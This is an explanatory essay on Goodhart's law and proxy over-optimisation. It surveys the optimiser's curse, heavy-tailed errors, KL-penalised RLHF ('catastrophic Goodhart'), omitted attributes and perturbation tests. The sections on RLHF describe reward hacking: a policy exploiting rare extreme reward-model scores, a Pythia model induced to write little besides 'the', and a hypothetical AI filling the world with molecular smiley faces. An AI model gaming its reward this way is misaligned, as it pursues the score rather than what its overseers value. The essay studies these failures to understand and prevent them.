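# Over-optimising proxy utilities, and tests that perturb the utility function

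## What does it mean to over-optimise a proxy utility?

A proxy utility is a score that a decision-maker maximises in place of something harder to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the familiar examples of test scores as a proxy for education, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Over-optimising a proxy means pursuing it so hard that what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. A university department that maximises its publication count may do more research at first, but its staff have limited time, and eventually they publish many variations of the same paper.

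One way to look for this danger in advance is to perturb the proxy. This means changing the scoring function by as much as it could plausibly be wrong, then checking whether the chosen course of action still looks good.

### Utilities, policies and the error between them

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An outcome here is a whole course of events, not a single moment. A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might meet. Since the agent rarely knows exactly what will follow, it compares policies by expected utility, the average of the utility over possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is under the policy:

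E(V|π) = Σ P(outcome|π) × V(outcome)

The true utility U scores outcomes by what people value. The optimiser is given a proxy utility V instead. Their difference, W = U − V, is the proxy error. W varies with the outcome, so it can be close to zero for every outcome seen so far and very large for others. Because expectations add, E(U|π) = E(V|π) + E(W|π) for any policy π.

The result of that subtraction depends on how U and V are scaled and shifted. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which policy is best, so decision theorists usually treat all such versions as the same function. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong points out that subtracting one family of equivalent functions from another leaves three free parameters (two scalings and a constant), while a single utility function has two. The size of the proxy error is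 therefore meaningful only once U and V share a scale.

A reader of Armstrong's post objected to W on other grounds. If U is beauty as one man, Gordon, sees it, nobody can observe U directly, and even asking Gordon only gives another measurement of his sense of beauty. This is true in practice, and it is why perturbation tests use guesses at W. But the definition only requires that the error exist, not that anyone can inspect it.

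The default policy π0 is the unoptimised behaviour, such as carrying on as before or doing nothing, that serves as the baseline for measuring harm. The V-optimal policy π* has the highest expected value of V. Optimisation pressure is, loosely, how hard the agent pushes from π0 towards π*. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes this precise by ranking all the options by V and keeping only the top fraction α. A smaller α means stronger pressure.

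### Two claims under one name

Problems with proxies are usually described by Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting monetary targets, and each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen, according to a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes", which the account describes as a humorous throwaway line. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

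Neither wording settles what happens to U. Armstrong, in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, separates two claims that people run together.

The first is that maximising V raises U less than maximising U would. This is close to a tautology. Define the Goodhart loss as the gap in true utility between the best available policy and the V-optimal one:

Goodhart loss = max over π of E(U|π) − E(U|π*)

No policy beats the maximum, so the loss cannot be negative, and it is zero only when π* is also best for U.

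The second claim is that strong maximisation of V eventually drives U down. This is an empirical claim and can be false. Its most serious version is harmful over-optimisation, where E(U|π*) < E(U|π0), so the agent would have done better to leave things alone. Neth makes the same distinction using "ideal" proxy loss, measured from the best achievable state, and "actual" proxy loss, measured from the status quo. The ideal loss is always at least as large as the actual loss, so harm implies a Goodhart loss, but not vice versa.

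In his toy example, a world has some amount x of happiness and some amount y of beauty, neither below zero, and limited resources impose 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is U = x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is V = x, and the proxy error W is y. The best feasible world has x = y ≈ 3.32 and U ≈ 6.64. Wherever the agent starts, maximising V leads to x ≈ 4.25 and no beauty, so U ≈ 4.25 and the Goodhart loss is about 2.4.

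Whether the agent does harm depends on where it starts. Suppose it raises happiness without reducing beauty until the budget binds, and then gives up beauty for more happiness. From a start at x = y = 3, U climbs from 6 to about 6.58 and then falls to 4.25, well below its starting value. From x = y = 2, U climbs from 4 to 6 and then falls to 4.25, which is still better than if the agent had done nothing. The agent overshoots the peak in both runs, but it over-optimises harmfully only in the first.

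In other settings, U never turns down. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let V equal U plus a random discrepancy (which is −W). U and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, and U varies more. As the threshold m that V must exceed rises, the expected value of U rises in proportion to m, without limit, but the correlation between U and V among the surviving options falls to zero. Those options are excellent as a group, but they all score so well on V that they hardly differ in it, so V can no longer rank them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign" Goodhart. The statistical regularity collapses, almost exactly as in Goodhart's adage, but nobody is worse off.

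Optimising a proxy further can stop helping without doing harm. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, true utility U has a ceiling and the discrepancy between U and the proxy V follows an exponential distribution. Past a certain α, further selection on V does not change the expected value of U. They reserve "strong" Goodhart for cases where U and V become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so that more selection lowers U. Which case applies depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values.

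The agent's capabilities matter too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy does worse than one following an uninformed policy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, under a further condition on the environment, some proxy carrying any given amount of information improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

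A good track record can't show which of these possibilities is true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between proxy and target describes outcomes in some reference population, whereas E(U|π) depends on what happens as a result of adopting a policy.

### Proxies that err in the good direction

Armstrong's argument that the second claim is special goes further than counterexamples. Take any U and V for which the claim holds, and construct another candidate for the true utility:

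U′ = 2V − U = V − W

Over the familiar range, U and V nearly agree, so U′ also nearly agrees with V, and past evidence fits U′ about as well as it fits U. But once U grows more slowly than V, U′ grows faster than V, and once U starts to fall, U′ grows more than twice as fast as V. If people valued U′, optimising the proxy hard would be very good for them.

In the happiness-and-beauty world, adding 3 to the proxy gives V = x + 3 and changes no decisions. Starting from x = y = 3, the functions V, U and U′ = x − y + 6 agree for as long as y stays at 3. At the V-optimal end point, V is about 7.25, U is 4.25 and U′ is about 10.25. The algebra is fine, but U′ looks odd because it implies that beauty makes a world worse.

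Armstrong offers more natural pairs. Somebody whose true aim is total or average welfare might use the proxy "do the best for the worst off". More generally, V could be a cautious version of U, such as its logarithm, scaled to match U in ordinary conditions. U then exceeds V at the extremes. One commenter found the logarithm a bit of a cheat, since without uncertainty an agent maximising log(U) takes the same actions as one maximising U. The same commenter gave a better example, U = x² + y with proxy V = x. As x grows, the agent's neglect of y matters relatively less.

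One commenter objected to the framing, arguing that U′ is rigged because Armstrong wrote V into its definition. The commenter took Goodhart's law to be about a proxy picked only because it correlated with the goal in past experience, and said such a proxy will almost certainly fail near the optimum. Armstrong answered that the relation is symmetric, since U equals 2V − U′ just as U′ equals 2V − U. V is assumed to be easy to define, so the two candidates are almost equally complex, and they share the same proxy. If people expect optimising V to go badly for U but not for U′, the reason must be something they already know about human values.

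Another commenter tried to say what that something is. Powerful optimisation takes the world far outside the conditions in which anyone observed U and V moving together, and their past correlation is not by itself a good reason to expect them to move together elsewhere. So by default the link breaks and U drifts back towards its average, as with GDP and human flourishing. Some pairs stay linked for a specific reason. GDP stays linked to "twice GDP minus flourishing" because it is part of the definition, and an object's mass will track its count of protons and neutrons a very long way out because physics ties them together.

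This seems the best of the replies, but it depends on the unstated premise that humans start above the average, since otherwise drifting back to it would not be a loss. A reader of *All I know is Goodhart* made that premise explicit, arguing that our world is already unusually good for humans compared with other possible worlds, so a random change will more often hurt than help. A second reader thought the starting point matters little, because a strong maximiser with a slightly wrong goal takes resources and control from people however badly off they already are.

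Others in the thread thought the direction of the error didn't matter, since Goodhart's law is about missing the target in either direction. Armstrong replied that in practice people use the law to predict decline, and that an upward miss is a suboptimal improvement rather than a disaster. He is right that the direction matters. V and its past agreement with U do not determine the sign of W in unfamiliar situations, so any test that perturbs V has to get its candidate errors from another source.

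### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Some of the everyday examples below come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019).

- *Regressional*: selecting for high V also selects for whatever makes V differ from U, an effect closely tied to the optimiser's curse. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets a team that plays less well than its height suggested.
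- *Extremal*: selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between V and U no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so damage forecasts based on it go wrong in the worst storms.
- *Causal*: acting to raise V fails to raise U, because the correlation did not run through the thing the agent changed. Umbrellas go with rain, but carrying one will not bring any.
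- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own aims exploits the fact that someone is using V. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Changing the utility function can directly expose the regressional and extremal mechanisms. Both need only selection, and both occur because V gives some outcomes the wrong score. Replacing V with V + W′, where W′ is a guess at the error, changes the scores of those outcomes. If π*'s lead depended on them, the lead shrinks or disappears.

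The causal mechanism also involves the agent's model of what its actions do. A farmer who wants rain might hand out umbrellas because he believes they cause it. If a large term for rain itself is added to his utility function, the umbrella policy still scores well, because his model predicts rain whenever umbrellas appear. The error is in P(outcome|π), so changing V can't correct it. This kind of error can occur even if the agent read the original data correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention windmills, which in sufficient numbers can alter the winds that justified building them. The cobra bounty has the same problem but involves a second party, so a penalty for live cobras won't expose the problem unless the model already includes people who might breed them.

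Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds of failure tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation increases. An extremal failure may be undetectable under weak optimisation. A perturbation test can in principle find it earlier, but only if someone has proposed a W′ that is large in an unvisited region. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that any prior (a probability distribution, fixed in advance, over what might be wrong) can be trusted to predict problems with proposals that an optimiser has tuned to score well under that same prior.

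## Why does picking the best-scoring option favour errors in the score?

An error in a score does more damage when someone uses that score to choose. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when the errors have no bias. They considered a decision-maker who spends, say, $50,000 on consultants to estimate what each course of action is worth, when finding the true values might cost millions. Each estimate may be unbiased, but the highest one will usually be too high.

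### The optimiser's curse

Let option i have true value Uᵢ and estimated value Vᵢ. An estimate is unbiased if Vᵢ would average out at Uᵢ over many repetitions of the analysis. Call the option with the highest estimate k, and the option that is truly best b. Then

V_k − U_k ≥ V_k − U_b ≥ V_b − U_b

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than k. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for b is unbiased and the noise doesn't affect which option is b. So the shortfall on the left, the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the shortfall averages exactly zero only if the noise never leads to a wrong choice.

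Suppose every option is worth 0 and the error in each estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the formula for the winner's score. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate falls below v, the chance that all n do is F(v) to the power n. The best of three estimates averages 0.85, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a thousand about 3.2, although the winning option is still worth 0. A single estimate has roughly a 1-in-1,500 chance of exceeding 3.2, but a thousand estimates give a thousand chances for one to do so.

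Average disappointment is largest when the options are equal in value. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. When the options are three units apart, it falls to 0.07. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 for the options worth −1, 0 and 1, which made disappointment seem to shrink faster than it does as the gaps between options grow. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to a simulation error and published a correction.

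Errors that all options share do much less damage. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess moves all the estimates together and doesn't favour any one plan. The curse therefore depends on how much W varies between options.

When all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the highest estimate is still the best bet, even though it tends to disappoint. Unequal noise is more dangerous. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on an explanatory website, gives an example with five actions worth 10 each, with noise of standard deviation 2, and five worth −20 each, with noise of standard deviation 100. The highest estimate will be around 12 among the good actions and around 96 among the bad ones. An agent that picks the highest estimate chooses a bad action about nine times in ten, for an average true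 value of about −17, compared with −5 for picking at random.

### Shrinking the estimates

The standard remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the agent writes down a prior, a probability distribution over what options of this sort are usually worth. It then replaces each estimate with the average true value that the prior and the estimate jointly imply. If the prior is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

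corrected estimate = μ + (V − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, this correction halves every estimate. The highest of a thousand estimates averages about 4.6 before correction and 2.3 after it, and the winner's true value also averages 2.3. The two averages match because the corrected estimate is already the expected true value given all the estimates, and choosing by those estimates adds no further information.

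When every option has the same noise, shrinking only corrects the forecast's bias and leaves the order unchanged. When the noise differs between options, shrinking can change which one is chosen. With a prior that matches the ten actions in Arbital's example (mean −5, standard deviation 15), the estimate of 96 shrinks to about −3, the estimate of 12 barely moves, and the agent picks a good action.

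This correction depends on the prior. If every option is worth 0 but the agent's prior has τ = 1, the best of a thousand scores 3.2, which shrinks to 1.6 when the true value is still 0. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people's priors will generally be wider than the true distribution, because they reflect ignorance, so some of the optimizer's curse remains. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. One answer is a hierarchical prior, which is learned partly from the options under comparison. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by someone who co-wrote a similar article published a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes that both articles relied on hierarchical analysis. Another approach is to choose an option using one set of estimates and forecast its value using a second, independent set. This gives an unbiased forecast without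 any prior, but the choice uses only half the information.

### Goodhart's Curse

The errors Smith and Winkler describe come from incomplete analysis, so more analysis would remove them. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's Curse" for what happens when the error is in the utility function itself. An agent could compute E(V|π) perfectly for every policy and still be wrong about the true utility U, because the proxy V overrates some outcomes. A more capable agent makes the problem worse, because it searches more policies and finds smaller flaws in V.

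This can happen without any ill will from the agent, which looks only for high V. Options that V overrates are unusually common among those with very high V. An optimiser that climbs towards higher scores without ever listing its options has the same problem, because it also climbs towards any upward error. Arbital also questions the Bayesian remedy here, because a wide enough search will find the flaws in the prior. Demski and Garrabrant's doubts about priors, described earlier, rest on the same point.

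A perturbation test will miss the curse if the tester draws candidate errors W′ that average zero and are independent of V. On average, E(V + W′|π*) then equals E(V|π*), so the chosen policy looks fine. The real W does not average zero after selection. In the halving example above, an option with score V has an expected W of −V/2, so the highest-scoring options have the worst expected errors.

According to Arbital, nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. Its article includes a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant, in which U and V follow a joint bell curve with positive correlation and only V is observable. Picking the highest V is then the best strategy and will probably obtain a very high U. The article also notes that the relation between a proxy and its target can be lopsided. An AI that maximised smiles might fill the world with tiny molecular smiley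 faces and no happiness, whereas one that maximised human happiness would produce more smiles than usual, though nowhere near the maximum.

### Why the tails matter

Garrabrant's example works because a bell curve so rarely produces extreme values. Fewer than 1% of the values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. By contrast, under a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, about half the values above 4 are also above 5. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

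A proxy score V is the true value U plus an overestimate, V − U (which is −W). *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, examines how a very high total is likely to arise. With bell curves, it most likely comes from a fairly high U plus a fairly high overestimate, because an extreme value of either is disproportionately improbable. With heavy tails, one extreme value usually accounts for nearly the whole total. If the overestimate has the heavier tail, that extreme value is nearly always the overestimate.

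This also changes how much the score should be shrunk. When U and the overestimate both follow bell curves, the discount is a constant fraction of the score, so a higher V always predicts a higher U. When U is light-tailed and the overestimate is heavy-tailed, that fraction grows with the score, until the options with the very highest scores are expected to be no better than average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse this for a U spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent overestimate that follows a power law. As they keep a smaller fraction α of the top scorers, expected U rises, drops sharply, and returns to 0.5, its value without selection. During the drop, U and V are negatively correlated among the selected options, because power-law overestimates that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. A worthless option (U = 0) needs a larger overestimate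 to pass than a perfect one (U = 1), so it tends to overshoot by more. For example, if the density of the overestimate falls as x to the power −3.5 and the threshold is 10, worthless options that pass have an average V of about 16.7, while perfect ones average 16.

The same initial correlation can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on how U and the errors are distributed. Suppose V and U have a correlation of 0.99 across all options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is to select no more strictly than the top 14%. For bell curves, their formula gives a useful correlation among the selected options down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. The 14% figure does not apply to every case with thick-tailed errors. When U also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the overestimate, the problem appears only under much stricter selection, at around the top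 one in four million in one of their examples.

Majka and El-Mhamdi allow U and the overestimate to depend on each other. For bell curves centred on zero, with a the variance of U, b the variance of the overestimate and c their covariance, expected U among options scoring above m approaches

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The benign result described earlier assumes a > b, which guarantees that a + c, the covariance between U and V before any selection, is positive. So with bell curves, a good track record is enough, because a proxy that starts out positively correlated with its target keeps raising the target however hard anyone selects, and one that will do harm is already negatively correlated.

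### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Developers of language models already try to limit over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgements of a model's answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is V and the language model before this training is π0. To keep the new policy close to π0, where the reward model is presumably more accurate, they subtract a penalty and maximise

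E(V|π) − β × KL(π‖π0)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ P(x|π) × log[P(x|π) / P(x|π0)]

It is zero when the policies behave identically, and it grows as π gives more probability to behaviour that was rare under π0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty fails if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π0. The policy only needs to produce answers scoring above some huge threshold t with a small probability, say 10/t, and otherwise behave like π0. This adds about 10 or more to expected V. With the 1/x³ tail, the policy's KL divergence from π0 is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000, so raising t allows the same gain with almost no penalty.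 With an exponential tail, the divergence is about 10 nats at both thresholds.

If the true utility U is light-tailed, a policy this close to π0 cannot have a noticeably higher expected U. Expected V can grow without limit while U stays at the level of the untrained policy, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if U and the overestimate are independent and both light-tailed, and U has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises expected U without limit.

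The unfavourable theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that a bounded reward would rule the problem out. Bounding the reward has a drawback when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards may be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

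They then looked at two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Pythia's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's for 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. They also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against a base of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take over 13 nats for a gain of about 0.02.

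This is decent evidence that those two models, under those policies, lacked the easily reached extreme scores that the theorem needs. It is weaker evidence about the error, V − U, because the experiments measured only V. They also covered only two fairly small models, and no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

The team had to induce the failure deliberately, using a reward model as U and adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Pythia 1B, trained on the sum with a KL penalty, ended up writing little besides "the", with proxy rewards above a billion. In a separate simulation, the team drew up to 65,536 options and kept the one with the highest V. The chosen option's U rose throughout when the errors followed a bell curve, but with moderately heavy-tailed errors it usually peaked at around 100 or 1,000 options and then declined.

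### Does independence hold?

Most of these results assume that U and the overestimate are independent, so that knowing an option's true value doesn't help predict how much V overrates it. Under that assumption, selecting on V can't do worse on average than a default of drawing at random, though the errors can remove all the benefit of optimising. A better option needs a smaller overestimate to reach any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets this as an exercise, and it holds whatever the tails look like.

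Light-tailed errors can still defeat selection if they are not independent of the true utility. Arbital's ten actions have unbiased, normally distributed errors, yet picking the best-scoring one does worse than picking at random, because the bad actions have the noisiest scores. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the true utility U follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy V equals U except where U is between −1 and 1, where V has normally distributed noise with twice the standard deviation of U. They say that expected U approaches 0 as selection gets stronger, but it should approach 1, because even among the noisy options a higher U makes the selection threshold easier to reach. Either way, expected U levels off at a mediocre value, whereas with independent light-tailed errors it would have risen without limit.

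In the worst case, constructed by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the overestimate averages zero and has the same variance at every level of U, but its tail is thickest where U is lowest. Strong selection then drives expected U down without limit, and checking the average or variance of the errors would not reveal the problem. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful case, large overestimates occur with small values of U, and a lighter-tailed error makes U fall faster, which is the opposite of the usual pattern.

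| True utility U | Overestimate V − U | Independent? | Expected U as selection strengthens | Ends below default? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve, varying less than U | Not required | Rises without limit | No | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Even, 0 to 1 | Exponential | Yes | Levels off | No | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Even, 0 to 1 | Power law | Yes | Rises, then returns to 0.5 | No | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
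| Exponential, average 1 | Power law, larger where U is small | No | Falls to 0, its minimum | Yes | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Tail thickest where U is worst | No | Falls without limit | Yes | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

The names for these regimes can mislead. The third row is strong Goodhart by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition but weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's, because they reserve "strong" for cases where U tends to its minimum. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean only that the outcome is no better than the default.

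U and the error are probably not independent in most cases that matter. Thomas and Kwa expect elaborate plans to have larger effects and also to be harder to evaluate, so the spread of U and the spread of the error would grow together. They allow that dependence can sometimes help, since a formal proof is both valuable and easy to check. Kwa and colleagues also cite indirect evidence from experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which optimising small reward models eventually lowered true utility. If reward models have light-tailed errors, independence would have prevented that decline, so Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation. They concede that those reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

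El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, V and U had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest V, 61,099, had a U of only 986, while the highest U available was 56,539. The heavy tail in this model came from a modest mistake about feedback between the algorithm and the user, and wasn't added by hand. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple example compelling evidence about practice.

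### Is the harmful case the default?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong regime is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so V will always differ from U. They say that avoiding the strong regime requires the error to have a thinner tail than U, which they think is unlikely because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that V leaves unconstrained. Nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write U down, so they want a limit on how far developers optimise.

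The theorems don't support the claim about the default. Avoiding the strong regime doesn't require a thinner-tailed error. In the second row of the table, U is bounded and the error is not, yet U only levels off. With independent bell curves, U keeps rising even if the error varies more than U does. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. The proofs also don't show how common each family is among real proxies. Uncertainty about which regime applies justifies caution, but it doesn't make the worst regime likely.

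Their claim about the breaking point holds up better. The breaking point depends on how error relates to true value among rare, extreme options, and ordinary data contains few of these. To show that harm is the normal outcome, they would need to explain why V's largest overestimates fall on bad options in particular. One possible reason is that what V counts competes for limited resources with what it omits.

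## When does misweighting or omitting something people value make optimisation harmful?

Competition for resources can make a proxy harmful without any noise or heavy tails. A reader gave an example in reply to *All I know is Goodhart*. True utility is U = x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so nobody has noticed that it matters, and the proxy is V = x. Both goods draw on the same pool of 20 units, so x + y ≤ 20. At the start, x = 2 and U = 22, with 8 units idle. Increasing x to 10 uses the idle units and raises U to 30. After that, each extra unit of x reduces y by one unit, so U falls. At x = 20, y is 0 and U is 20, below its starting value.

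The proxy error W = 2y stays at 20 throughout the first stage, so V tracks U perfectly until the pool runs out.

The reader gave three conditions for this kind of failure: the goods compete for the same resources, the omitted good is more valuable, and its quantity has never changed. The second condition is enough to make U decline, but not enough to cause harm. If y has weight w instead of 2, U starts at 2 + 10w and ends at 20. U falls after x = 10 whenever w is above 1, but it ends below its starting value only if w is above 1.8. With w = 1.5, for example, U rises from 17 to 25, then falls to 20.

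The amount of idle resources also matters. With a pool of only 12 units, the agent would have to take from y immediately, and U would fall steadily from 22 to 12. The reader concluded that someone could know the form of U, the form of the constraint and the number of missing goods, and still not know when to stop optimising.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this mechanism into a general model. A state of the world has n attributes, and people want more of each. U depends on all of them, while V depends on only some and increases with each one it includes. A cost function, which also increases with every attribute, determines which states are feasible. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The model has no uncertainty, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing the final state of the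 world.

The first theorem is that if the optimisation converges to a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly without affecting V, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that V includes. That would raise V, so the optimisation would not have converged.

This doesn't yet make the final state bad, because the omitted attributes might matter very little. The second theorem gives a condition under which it is bad. For every utility level u, the set of states that meet the cost limit and have U of at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the cost limit or bring U below u. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute has a low enough floor, maximising V eventually brings U down to u or below. How low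 the floor must be depends on u.

The proof starts with the set of states within the resource limit where U is at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest V. From that state, the agent can raise V further by lowering the omitted attribute and using the freed resources, provided the attribute is above its floor. The new state has a higher V than any state in the set, so its U must be below u. A thorough optimiser ends up in such a state whatever route it takes.

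The happiness-and-beauty world from earlier, with its limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, meets the condition. The agent stopped at U ≈ 4.25 because beauty could not fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would give up ten more units of beauty to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and U would drop to about −5.7. Happiness can never exceed 4.32 in this world, so lowering the floor further would only make the outcome worse.

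Terrible trades like this come from diminishing returns or rising costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, which is roughly how much U gains per unit of resources spent on it. They show that the compactness condition holds if three things are true:

- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and eventually approaches zero
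- U and the cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute
- marginal costs never fall below some positive number.

The reader's example has constant sensitivities and fails the compactness condition, because if x has no lower bound, giving up x to gain y raises U without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that every incomplete proxy does harm there. Optimising V = x still does harm, but optimising V = y would lead straight to the best state.

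Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, and V counts only revenue and engagement. In their plots, U rises, levels off and then falls below its starting value, whichever pair of attributes V includes. The example doesn't quite meet the conditions of the second theorem, although they say it does and that this explains the result. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The agent therefore stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1, the other two at 0, and U at about 14.1 out of a possible 20. Whether the optimisation is harmful depends on the starting values. If diversity and well-being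 begin at 6.5 and the other two at 1, U falls from 15 to 14.1. If diversity and well-being begin at 5 instead, U rises from 12 to 14.1.

The damage depends on the agent taking resources from attributes that V ignores. If it could hold those attributes fixed, and V scored the rest exactly as U would, every gain in V would be an equal gain in U. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people replace V at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because an agent might destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in V. The safest choice is then to switch it off at once. But if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly, a proxy built from the currently most sensitive attributes guarantees some improvement. If people also update V so that it always covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others fixed, the world converges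 to the best state.

Neth objects that this last scheme requires people to measure every attribute and how much it contributes to U. If they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy.

### How much does the omitted thing have to matter?

Neth also thinks the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it only shows that U would fall if the floors were low enough. In the happiness-and-beauty world, for example, beauty's floor is too high for an agent starting from x = y = 2 to do harm.

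The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. If U never falls below some value, the states with at least that much utility include every state within the resource limit, and those states are not a bounded set once the floors are ignored. But proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces U = x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), an S-shaped function that squeezes the values between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better. The agent ends up in the same state and people like it just as little, but the condition no longer holds. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* likewise proves its results for rewards between −1 and 1, and calls it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid.

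Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where U is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the present one.

Maximising V drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, so Minimal Balance implies a positive Goodhart loss and Actual Balance implies harmful over-optimisation. The reader's example satisfies Actual Balance because U is 22 in the starting state and at most 20 in any state with y = 0. With w = 1.5, the example no longer satisfies Actual Balance because U starts at 17.

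Neth motivates Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget. A good settlement would rarely give nothing to everyone who was absent from the negotiation. The idea behind Actual Balance is that the present world is already somewhat well-rounded. Both conditions also assume less about the utility function than compactness does, because Actual Balance depends only on how it ranks states, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best.

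Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem already shows that the omitted attributes end up at their floors, and Actual Balance then assumes that such worlds are worse than this one. The condition is still useful because people can judge it without writing down U. They can ask whether V ignores anything whose complete loss would outweigh any gain elsewhere, though to answer they have to think of the missing attribute.

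Harm can also occur when Actual Balance fails. Suppose U is the sum of the square roots of the quantities of three goods, the total quantity can't exceed 3, and V counts only the first good. From a start of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, U is about 2.0. Maximising V puts everything into the first good and lowers U to about 1.73. If V omitted only one good, maximising it would split the budget equally between the other two and raise U to about 2.45. A test that considers one missing attribute at a time would therefore not reveal the harm from omitting two.

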